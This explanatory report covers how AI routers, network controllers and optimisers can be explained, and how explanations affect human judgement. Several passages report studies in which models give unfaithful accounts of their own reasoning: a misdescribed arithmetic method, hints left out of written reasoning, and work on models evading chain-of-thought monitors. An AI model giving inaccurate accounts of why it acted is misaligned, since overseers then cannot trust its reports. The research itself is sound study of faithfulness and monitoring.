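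Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to build the copy from concepts that engineers already use. Their system, DeRAN, controls a 5G mobile network. It first condenses dozens of raw measurements into a few of these concepts, such as the signal quality and load of each cell (the area that one antenna serves). It then replaces the neural network with short formulas or rules over those concepts. One rule moves a phone to a neighbouring cell if that cell's signal is better by more than 0.12 and its load is below 0.47, on scales from 0 to 1.

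They tested it on an indoor network with 14 phones, where the task was to divide capacity between different kinds of traffic. DeRAN earned 87% of the original network's median reward (the score it was trained to maximise). SymbXRL, a rival method, earned 73%, and a Metis tree earned 51%, a far larger loss than the under 2% that Meng and colleagues reported for their own tasks. Lu and colleagues say the tree's abrupt yes-or-no splits cannot express a smooth trade-off between several kinds of traffic. The comparison comes from the team behind DeRAN, but it suggests that an operator should measure a copy on its own system before relying on figures from someone else's.

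| Copy | Original system | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metis tree | Video quality | Same decision | 84.3% |
| Metis tree | Data-centre traffic | Same decision | 93.6% |
| Trustee tree | VPN detector | F1 agreement | 1.00 |
| Dmitruka and Freivalds's tree | Power grid | Same first choice | 78.3% |
| DeRAN formulas | 5G capacity | Share of median reward | 87% |

Unlike the other figures, the last one measures reward, and a copy can earn a good reward while making different decisions from the original. DeRAN missed its speed targets less often than the network it copied because an added safety step replaces risky actions. This is good for phone users, but it makes DeRAN a poor guide to why the original network acted as it did. DeRAN's formulas are meant to run in place of the network, and if they do, operators can read the real reasons for its decisions in the formulas.

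### Tracing the computation inside a language model

Some routers are language models that read a ticket and write the name of a queue. Anyone with the model's weights can examine the computation that leads from the ticket to the queue name.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. They trained a substitute for part of the model, built from units called features, which are easier to match to recognisable ideas than the model's neurons are. For a given prompt, they recorded which features were active and how strongly each influenced the others and the answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from input to output.

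When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. The researchers then tested the graph against the model itself, the kind of check that the VPN tree failed. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer became Sacramento.

The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said at the time that even on short prompts the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needed several hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. The graphs also didn't explain why the model drew on particular earlier words at each step, so on the refund ticket they would not show why it drew on "hospital".

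In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for drawing such graphs on models whose weights are public. A shop that runs its own routing model with public weights could try them on a disputed ticket, but one that rents its router would have to ask the provider. The analysis takes several hours a ticket, so neither could do it for every complaint.

### Asking the model why

Asking the system takes seconds, but the same research shows that its explanation can be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel processes, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit. The model correctly answered 95. When asked how it had got there, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one, which did not match what the researchers had found inside the model.

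Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. This looks more promising, because the text exists before the decision and can influence it. Anthropic tested whether the text reveals what influenced the answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the written reasoning gave a different route to the answer.

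The researchers knew the cause because they had added the hint themselves and seen the answer change, which makes the experiment persuasive. An operator could run the same kind of test by taking a hundred old tickets, adding "premium customer" to each, and picking out those that change queue. She could then count how many of the model's stated reasons for those tickets mention the customer's status. If few do, she knows not to repeat the model's reasons to customers.

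A model's written reasoning is probably more reliable when the task is too hard to do without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that a model that needs written steps to reach its answer has difficulty leaving the real ones out. This is less reassuring for routing, because a capable model can probably sort a support ticket without written steps, and any it does write may have played no part in the decision.

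Newer models are not necessarily easier to understand. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable, meaning that it is harder to tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. Operators may also be unable to read the reasoning at all. Anthropic's API, for example, rejects attempts to extract it.

### The question can change the answer

Asking for a reason can also affect the decision. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 language models choose between pairs of gambles. A gamble might offer a 70% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, for an average payoff of $70. For the same gambles, the models were told to give only the choice, to add one sentence of explanation, or to add a brief mathematical justification. The researchers repeated each question ten times and measured how closely the choices followed the higher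 average payoff.

The instruction mostly affected conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning. Asking for one sentence usually brought their choices closer to the higher payoff, but asking for mathematics often moved them away again. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek R1, hardly changed.

Choosing between gambles is very different from routing support tickets, and the study used only three basic pairs. It also did not separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it. But the request for an explanation is in the prompt from the start, so it could influence the choice even if the model writes the choice first.

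Suppose the shop's routing model normally returns only a queue name, and the manager audits last month's disputed tickets by rerunning them with "explain your choice" added. The model may choose differently this time, and even where it makes the same choice, its reason comes from the rerun, not the original decision. If she wants reasons from the model, she should request them on every ticket from the start, so that each reason at least comes from the same run as the decision that reached the customer.

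### What each method entitles an operator to claim

The accountant could get any of the following replies about how the first router handled the premium customer's ticket. The entries for the last two methods assume that the router is a language model.

| Method | A claim it supports | A claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | "Measured from a ticket with neither factor, length gets 0.4 of the score and premium status 0.3." | "Premium status made little difference." |
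| LIME | "For tickets very like this one, the score moves roughly in this way." | Anything about tickets that are very different |
| Counterfactual test | "Without the premium account, this version of the router sends the same ticket to the small model." | "The large model was worth the money." |
| Decision-tree copy | "A copy that usually matches the router, and matched it here, took this path." | "The router followed this rule." |
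| Attribution graph | "These internal features influenced the choice, and changing them changed it." | "Nothing else played a part." |
| The model's own account | "The model gave this reason." | "This was the reason." |

The counterfactual test is the best place for most operators to start. It requires no access to the score, and the result describes the router itself in terms a customer or an accountant can understand. The manager should run it soon after the complaint and write down the date.

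## Can a router be built so that its reasons are readable?

Decision-tree copies and feature attributions explain a router from the outside, so somebody has to check each explanation against the router itself. If people could read the router's own working, they wouldn't need a separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 article cited in *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes (models whose working nobody can follow) and "use interpretable models instead".

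The VPN detector shows why a readable design is attractive. If the three-test tree that copied the detector had made the decisions itself, the path each case took through the tree would have been the whole reason for its decision.

One objection is that readability can reduce accuracy, because a router limited to quantities that people understand has to ignore any pattern they have no name for. Another is that the readable part may cover too little. The support desk's keyword rule, for example, is clear about the word "lawyer" but doesn't cover a hospital stay.

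### Topaz: matching skills to tasks

*Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (Okamoto, Erol and Riedl, 2026) describes Topaz, a router for jobs that software splits into several tasks. Topaz rates both models and tasks on eight skills: mathematics, logic, code, tool use (operating other software), factual knowledge, writing, following instructions and summarising.

A model's skill scores come from public benchmarks. A language model first estimates how much each benchmark tests each skill, using weights that add up to 1. It gives BFCL, a test of calling software functions, a weight of 0.70 for tool use and 0.15 each for logic and following instructions. Topaz then divides each model's result on a benchmark by the best result any of the models achieved, and takes a weighted average:

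C(s) = sum over benchmarks of [relative result × weight for skill s] ÷ sum of the weights for skill s

The language model also reads a description of each task. It sets the weight R(s) of each skill, the task's complexity k, and its quality sensitivity q, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much it matters to get the task right. Developers can change q themselves. The match between a model and a task is

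match = sum over skills of min(1, C(s) ÷ (k × R(s))) × R(s)

The "min" caps the credit for each skill. A model that summarises better than the task requires gets no extra credit, so a cheap model can tie with an expensive one on easy work.

Topaz then weighs the match against the price:

score = q × (1 − c) × match − c × (1 − q) × cost

Here c is the cost sensitivity of the whole job, and cost runs from 0 for the cheapest model to 1 for the most expensive. Neither bracket can fall below 0.01, so quality still counts slightly when c is 1. When c is 0, Topaz ignores cost. Topaz gives the task to the model with the highest score.

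Suppose the support desk sets c to 0.5 and has two models to choose from:

| Model | Match | Cost | Score if q = 0.4 | Score if q = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Cheap | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

With q at 0.4, the strong model scores 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.19 for quality, minus a cost penalty of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, for a total of 0.04. The cheap model scores 0.16 with no penalty, so it wins. With q at 1.0, the cost penalty almost disappears and the strong model wins.

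The two scores are equal when q is about 0.77, which anyone can work out from the formula without rerunning anything. If the refund ticket had gone to the cheap model under these settings, the manager could say that the desk rated such tickets at 0.4 for quality, and that a rating of 0.8 would have sent this one to the strong model. That explanation describes a policy somebody could change, which the 0.58 from her learned router did not.

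Topaz can also work to a fixed budget. It then looks for the combination of models with the highest total quality the budget allows, so it can choose a model for one task because of another task.

### A customer-support case study

Okamoto and colleagues tried Topaz on a support desk much like the shop's, with six tasks and five models. The table shows which model won each task at three levels of cost sensitivity.

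| Task | q | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket classification | 0.65 | Gemini 3 Pro | Mistral Small | Mistral Small |
| Knowledge-base search | 0.55 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Mistral Small |
| Technical diagnosis | 1.00 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Refund calculation | 0.95 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Mistral Small |
| Response drafting | 0.90 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Mistral Small |
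| Escalation summary | 0.40 | Gemini 3 Pro | Mistral Small | Mistral Small |

At the highest cost sensitivity, the router sends refund calculations to Mistral Small, which scores 0.51 in mathematics compared with Gemini's 0.999. Based on the published scores, the match for that task falls from 0.70 to about 0.46. A developer would want to know this in advance, because a customer could receive the wrong refund. The tradeoff does appear in the written explanation, as a sacrifice of mathematical reasoning to meet strict cost limits.

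To produce these explanations, Topaz gives a language model the log of a decision, with its settings, match scores, costs and final scores, and asks for three or four sentences. Okamoto and colleagues argue that the explanation reflects the actual decision because it is based on the actual numbers. But the explanation can still misstate them. According to the explanation for c = 0, Claude Opus won technical diagnosis and knowledge-base search through "superior logical reasoning and tool-use capabilities". Claude's logic score is 0.966, lower than Gemini's 0.988, so its lead on technical diagnosis came entirely from tool use. Logic has no weight in the scoring for knowledge-base search.

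The lead was also tiny, at 0.711 against 0.709. The explanation omits this because the writing model is instructed to leave out raw numbers. The support desk manager should therefore use the explanation as a guide to the log, and check the log before repeating the explanation to anyone.

Okamoto and colleagues don't report testing the explanations with developers, support staff or customers. They say the explanations let developers verify that savings haven't lowered quality, but the case study shows only which model Topaz would choose, not how well the models did the work.

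### Where the skill scores come from

Topaz's arithmetic is readable from the skill scores onwards, but the way those scores are produced is harder to defend. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, assigned BFCL a 70% weight for tool use and generated a one-sentence reason for each weight. Somebody would have to check those reasons too. Gemini 3 Flash comes from the same company as one of the candidate models. This doesn't prove bias, but an auditor would probably ask about it.

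The benchmarks also differ greatly from support-desk work. Five of the ten test mathematics, programming or science, and none uses a set of customer complaints. The writing scores come entirely from two sets of ratings on Arena.ai, a website where people vote for the answers they prefer. Even weak models get fairly high ratings on such scales, so Mistral's 0.87 for writing may reflect the rating scale more than the quality of its prose.

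The routing also depends heavily on a factor of 0.2, by which Topaz multiplies every skill score before comparing skills with requirements. Okamoto and colleagues chose this factor by hand after trying nine values, because without it most models matched most tasks perfectly. On their published figures, every model would match all six tasks perfectly without it, and the cheapest model would be chosen for every task once cost had any weight. They consider a hand-picked factor easier to audit than a learned one, which is fair, since anyone can see it and try another value. But a manager who asked why the factor is 0.2 would learn only that this value separates the models well.

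Even a readable formula can mislead someone who reads it quickly. Technical diagnosis has a weight of 0.40 for logic and 0.30 for tool use, so logic seems to count for more. But where a model falls short of the requirement, the weight cancels out:

(C ÷ (k × R)) × R = C ÷ k

All five models fall short on both skills in this task, so a point of logic counts as much as a point of tool use. The weight only caps how much a skill can contribute.

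Topaz also doesn't explain what happens after it chooses a model. It can show why the refund ticket went to the cheap model, but not why that model wrote the refusal the customer complained about. Okamoto and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave monitoring models' answers to later work.

### Routing on named concepts

*Routesplain* (Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step router for questions about software. The first step turns a question into named concepts, such as the type of task, the subject area, the programming language, the human language and an estimate of complexity. The second step picks a model using only those concepts, not the text of the question.

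The concepts explain the router's choice faithfully in a strict sense, because the second step uses nothing else. People can also correct them. If the router labels a question about Rust code as PHP, a programmer can change the label and run the second step again. To check that the concepts affect the choice, the researchers made up thousands of sets of concepts and changed only the programming language in each. The probability of choosing one of the three best models for the new language rose by 37 percentage points.

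Both steps are small neural networks, so nobody can read how the first turned the text into labels or how the second turned the labels into a choice of model. But the second step is much easier to investigate, because an analyst can change one named concept at a time instead of guessing which of many possible rewordings might matter.

The researchers tested the router with 16 models on eight kinds of software task. The strongest opaque router they compared it with was a neural network that chose a model directly from the question. They trained both routers at 20 settings for how much weight to give cost, four of which appear here.

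| Weight on cost | Routesplain, % correct | Opaque router, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| 0.4 | 60.5 | 61.5 |
| 1 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| 3 | 55.5 | 54.3 |

The opaque router was clearly ahead at two of the 20 levels and narrowly ahead at a third, Routesplain was ahead at one, and the rest were too close to call. Readability therefore lowered the score by about 1.2 points when the operator ignored price, and usually by little or nothing when price mattered. Štorek and colleagues claim in their abstract that Routesplain equals or surpasses every opaque rival. That slightly overstates the result, which is still evidence against the idea that a readable router must be much worse.

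To find the weakest concept, they then replaced the router's predicted labels with the correct ones, one group at a time. Correcting the complexity labels raised accuracy by 3.0 to 4.1 points, while correcting the others made almost no difference.

This finding weakens the case for human correction. The researchers define a question's complexity as the share of models that fail on it, so the correct label is known only after all 16 models have tried. A programmer can recognize a question about Rust, but correcting that label did not improve overall accuracy. The label that matters is complexity, and she cannot tell in advance that 11 of the 16 models will get the question wrong. The gain of three to four points is also an optimistic estimate, because the correct complexity labels come from the same results used to score the router. The researchers substituted the labels automatically instead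 of having people correct them.

A shop that wanted such a router would have to choose its own concepts and label a large set of old tickets with them. Štorek and colleagues warn that a list of concepts may be too coarse to capture the differences between questions. If the shop's list had no entry for personal circumstances, the hospital stay could affect the route only by accident, through another label. But the manager could see this from the list, truthfully tell the customer that the router was not designed to consider such circumstances, and then ask for the concept to be added.

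Some routers have reasons that are only partly readable. *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) extracts readable features from a question, such as its type, difficulty and required knowledge. Its router reached 89.2% of the best possible quality on a benchmark of older models. However, it feeds these features into a neural network along with a numerical summary of the whole text, so the readable features don't fully explain its choice.

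Agrawal and Gupta show one example decision, in which a biology question went to the model Mixtral. The stated reason is that the question needs specialised biological knowledge. This describes the question fairly but doesn't explain why it went to Mixtral rather than to one of the ten other available models.

### Do opaque routers earn their opacity?

An operator might accept an unreadable router if it chose models much better than a simple one. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routers on common sets of questions, using 33 models. In a test with 20 small models, the four leading routers scored about the same. One of them, Avengers, needs no neural-network training. It groups similar past questions and sends each new question to a model that did well on the group it best matches.

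The leading routers also did about as well as a much cruder method, which sends every question from a given dataset to whichever model is best on that dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of routing may come from broad distinctions, such as telling mathematics from code. Kassem and colleagues saw that the routers they tested also relied on such distinctions. If these distinctions are most of what an opaque router has learned, an operator could write them down as a short list of rules.

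EmbedLLM, an opaque router built on a trained neural network, also had no advantage on questions that few models can answer, where subtle patterns should matter most. On the 410 questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, EmbedLLM was correct 23.2% of the time and Avengers 24.6%.

In a second test, with 13 larger models at very different prices, routing was sometimes worthwhile. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or matched it for up to 31.7% less money. A version of Avengers had the best or nearly the best accuracy at almost every price. Several more elaborate routers couldn't match GPT-5. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate, but it chose from its own pool of models, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

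An even simpler method also does well. *Generalising LLM Routing using Past Performance Retrieval* (Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and Gourru, 2026) introduces a router and compares it with a plain average over the 40 most similar past questions. Across five benchmarks, the average did as well as the router or better. This is persuasive because the researchers were testing their own design.

At the support desk, such a router would find the 40 old tickets most like the refund request and compare how well each model had handled them. The manager could read those tickets. If none mentioned a hospital or a missed deadline, she would know that the router had based its choice on cases unlike this customer's. These tickets are the basis of the decision, unlike the training examples that Kassem and colleagues looked up.

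She still couldn't see why the router treated those 40 tickets as similar, because a neural network turns each ticket into numbers before the router compares them. The shop would also need to run the models on a sample of the old tickets and judge the answers to learn how well each model performed. Nearest-neighbour routing is simple, but in the test by Štorek and colleagues, a router of this kind did worse than Routesplain.

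These two comparisons give an operator good reason to ask a vendor for proof that an opaque router beats a simple one. Neither included Topaz or Routesplain, though, so they don't show that a readable router will match the best opaque one on a given desk's tickets.

### Optimisers that people can follow

An optimiser is already readable in one sense, because people wrote down its goal and its limits as equations. Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Optimization*, argue that this is of little use to most of the people the optimiser affects. Software that plans delivery routes may take thousands of steps to reach an answer, too many for anyone to follow. Analysts have tools such as shadow prices, which measure how much the result would improve if one limit were slightly looser, but these are little help to a nurse who wants to know why she got a night shift.

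The authors distinguish four groups of people, who need different explanations:

| Who is asking | A typical question |
|---|---|
| The model's owner | Does the model capture our rules correctly? |
| The operator | Will this route fail if traffic increases by 15%? |
| The person affected | Why did I get this shift? |
| An auditor or regulator | Can you prove that the fairness limits applied? |

They want designers to build explanation into the optimiser, and they describe three ways to do it. Designers can limit how complicated a solution may be, for instance by capping the number of segments in a driver's route. They can make ease of explanation part of the goal and accept a slightly worse result. They can also have the software search in steps that a person could retrace.

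Using readable rules can make a router's decisions much worse. In the two-driver example, any customer would understand the rule "job 1 always gets its nearest driver", but it raises the total driving time from 11 minutes to 16. Aydın and colleagues offer a proposal and do not measure such losses.

They also describe a less demanding approach, which explains only the difference between the route the software chose and the one the driver expected. A driver who expected Route A may only need to hear that roadworks have affected it today. Schild and colleagues, whose work they discuss, look for a small set of traffic conditions that is enough to explain the difference. This works well when the cause is a blocked road, but it is harder when the cause is another customer's job.

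The knapsack problem, a standard exercise in optimisation, has the same difficulty. The task is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Suppose a delivery drone can carry 10 kg and there are three parcels: one of 6 kg worth 10 points, one of 5 kg worth 8, and one of 5 kg worth 7. The best load is the two lighter parcels, worth 15 points together. The most valuable parcel stays behind because taking it would mean leaving both of the others. Its owner might be told that it was "too heavy", even though the drone could have carried it.

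Wolfgang Garn of the University of Surrey and Mehrdad Amirghasemi of the University of Wollongong used this problem to test a way of explaining optimisers. According to the University of Surrey's *We trust AI with life and death decisions*, a machine-learning model learns the structure of the optimiser's decisions, and explanation methods then show which limits and trade-offs mattered. The output is an explanation in plain language, for example that the load contained too many heavy items.

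This can work alongside an operator's existing software, so the operator doesn't have to rebuild it. But the explanation describes the learned model, so it needs the same check as any other surrogate. The University of Surrey announcement gives no figure for how often the learned model agreed with the optimiser. It also warns that people trust such systems blindly, but that can't be tested with a knapsack problem, because nobody has to decide whether to accept the answer.

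## Do explanations help operators judge whether a decision was right?

To find out whether people trust a system too readily, researchers have to show them both right and wrong decisions and count how many of each they accept. Suppose the shop asks its support manager to approve the router's choices before the tickets go out. Next to the refund ticket she sees "small model", perhaps with a reason. She can accept that choice or send the ticket to the large model instead.

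Researchers measure four effects that giving an operator a reason for a routing decision might have. It could improve her understanding of how the router works, raise her trust in it, make her more likely to accept a right choice, or make her more likely to override a wrong one. The shop needs both of the last two, because it loses money or goodwill when she accepts a wrong choice (over-reliance) or overrides a right one.

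Understanding and trust are easier to study than the quality of decisions, because a questionnaire is enough, but they are a poor guide to it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies, describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise rated counterfactual explanations above two other kinds for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those ratings don't show whether the participants would have caught more mistakes with counterfactual explanations. In another experiment in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

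### How agreement can pass for good judgement

The table gives invented counts for 100 tickets, 80 of which the router sent to the right model. There are only two models, so overriding a wrong choice always selects the right one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices the manager accepts (of 80) | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong choices the manager accepts (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
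| All choices she accepts | 68 | 84 |
| Tickets that reach the right model | 72 | 72 |

With explanations, the manager agrees with the router much more often, but the number of tickets that reach the right model does not increase, because she accepts eight more good choices and eight more bad ones. She would have done better to approve every choice, which would have sent 80 tickets to the right model.

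A study that tested only the 80 good choices would report that explanations raised her accuracy from 75% to 85%. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has this weakness because, as the researchers acknowledge, it used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Its result can't show whether the explanations would also have led people to accept bad advice.

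An accurate system can also hide the problem. If the router were right about 95 tickets and the manager accepted right and wrong choices at the same rates as in the table, explanations would raise the number of tickets that reach the right model from about 74 to about 82. Her judgment would seem to have improved, even though she would be catching fewer mistakes.

### Experiments that include wrong advice

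In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that explanations had often improved people's results in earlier research, but that the AI alone would have done better still. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants, recruited online, judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test.

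Some participants worked alone, a second group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence level, and a third group also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the most influential words, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument. On the reviews, the researchers also offered a bonus that nobody could earn just by copying the AI.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the highlighted words were right 88% of the time, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the table.

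The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving people's results by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing a few obvious errors.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how an AI model with a systematic bias affected the diagnoses of 457 clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three diagnoses was. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

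| AI advice | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with image explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with image explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model. The data are consistent with a benefit of up to 7.2 points, but even a benefit that large would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says a clinician has to understand "what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". An image can accurately show which part of an X-ray influenced a model, but it only helps a clinician who realises that this part should not have mattered.

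*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a newer experiment, reports more encouraging results. The researchers measured the share of trials in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised this share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the AI was wrong, the researchers found no measurable fall in how often people corrected it, though they could have missed a small one. This is evidence that explanations don't always increase over-reliance. However, people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when it gave separate advice for each type of input.

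### What hundreds of experiments show together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. To compare different tasks, it measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. On tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as routing does, that gap was 0.27. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference.

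Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which one team used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, what matters most at the support desk is whether the manager is better than the router at predicting which model will answer well, and she may not be.

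Most of the AI systems in that review did not generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time, however, AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation.

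The gain is measured against people working alone, and anyone who agrees more often with a better system will improve on that measure, so the result may not be a reversal. The researchers report no similar link when they compare the person and system together with the better of the two alone. They also call the analysis exploratory and warn that it doesn't establish cause, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The 2026 figures are a reason to run more experiments on explanations, but they don't show that explanations help people catch mistakes.

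### What people without technical training misread

Highlighted words can mislead, even though they look easy to understand. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a film review that opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI wrongly labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights show what influenced the AI, but a reader in a hurry may take them as proof that the reviewer liked the film. On the refund ticket, a highlight on "return period" could make the small model look like a sensible choice to a manager who stops reading before the hospital stay.

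In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, highlighting the evidence for both answers reduced over-reliance compared with highlighting one side, presumably because it made people consider the alternative. But in the main study, participants were less likely to call these two-sided explanations useful. A shop that chose a format based on staff preference could easily pick the one that leads to more over-reliance.

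People also tend to believe long written explanations that sound plausible, without checking whether they are accurate or logical, according to earlier findings summarised in *Adjust for Trust* (2025). But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants said they had looked for logical fallacies in an explanation to judge whether the advice was reliable.

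The same researchers found that people who used the AI's explanations more tended to say they relied on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to say they relied on it less. The links were fairly weak, and people already wary of the AI may simply prefer to look at the evidence. But if the manager has time to read only one, the customer's message is probably better than a paragraph about why the router chose the small model.

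### Overrides at work

Participants in laboratory studies usually have one decision to consider and nothing else to do, whereas staff who work with an algorithm every day have deadlines and habits, as well as knowledge that the software lacks.

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes the field experiment closest to this question. It took place at a large fashion company, where employees decide how many products to send to each store, and compared two models that performed about equally well. Employees could see how one model worked, but not the other. When employees felt very uncertain about a decision, those using the model they could not interpret accepted more of its recommendations and got better results.

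Interviews with 14 employees suggested that people who could see the readable model's workings rejected good recommendations because they overestimated how well they understood a complex process. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting". Employees may have been more willing to accept the unreadable model because respected colleagues had helped develop and test it.

This finding weakens the case that a readable router will lead to better overrides. But the employees who trusted the unreadable model did well because the model was good. Trusting a bad model as much would have hurt their results, and a colleague's endorsement would not have helped them notice a particular mistake.

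Delivery crews override their instructions far more often. Supply Chain Management Review's *Learning from route plan deviations in last mile delivery* reports that crews at a large soft-drinks company departed from the planned order of stops on three out of four deliveries. Li and Phillips studied the company's crews in Mexico and the United States and found that those with more customers were more likely to leave the plan and to make the route longer. A longer route can still be the right one, because planning tools often don't account for when a customer can take a delivery or which streets are usually jammed.

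At the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, software tells workers which items to pack in which box. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that packing took longer as a result. The researchers attribute some departures to workers knowing something the software doesn't and having a better solution, and others to instructions that are hard to carry out or that workers would rather not follow.

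The researchers then built software that predicted when a worker would switch to a larger box and adjusted the instruction beforehand instead of explaining it. In a randomised test on the packages the software targeted, the switching rate fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing took 4.5% less time.

Workers may also depart from an instruction for reasons unrelated to the quality of the decision behind it. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) studies how workers in Amazon's warehouses resist the systems and metrics used to manage their work, partly by finding ways to "trick" them. An operator who treats every override as evidence that the algorithm was wrong will misread some overrides.

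A heavy workload can make people either more or less likely to follow software's recommendations. According to IESE Business School, most pricing managers at the fashion chain Zara were more likely to depart from the recommendations when they had too many to check. Perhaps people under pressure do whatever takes the least thought, which for an experienced manager may be following her own habits.

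Zara later changed its dashboards to make it easier for managers to interpret how much revenue their own prices had earned. The managers who had overridden the software most then followed its recommendations more. This feedback showed managers the results of their decisions but did not explain how the software had reached its recommendations.

### Does the explanation let anyone check the answer?

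Fok and Weld theorize that the experiments had mixed results because an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Most explanations describe how the AI arrived at its recommendation, and that description can be believable even when the recommendation is bad.

Fok and Weld's main evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In 24, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of these, people and AI together failed to beat the better of the two working alone. In the other three they did beat it, but they also did so without explanations. In the remaining five results, people could verify the answer, and the combination beat both the person alone and the AI alone every time. This fits the theory closely, but five is a small number, and Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as verifiable.

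They also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps someone check the answer. If another program flagged that the refund ticket mentions a hospital stay, the manager could use that detail to judge the router's choice, even though it played no part in the router's calculation. But she couldn't use it to tell the customer why the router chose the small model.

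Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, show that a verifiable explanation is not always enough for people to judge whether a decision was right. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI recommended one of four exits from a maze and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

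The first experiment used mazes of three sizes. Drawing the path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but made no difference in the small and medium ones, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. They explain that following the AI's path in a small maze takes about as much effort as solving the maze, while in a large one it takes much less.

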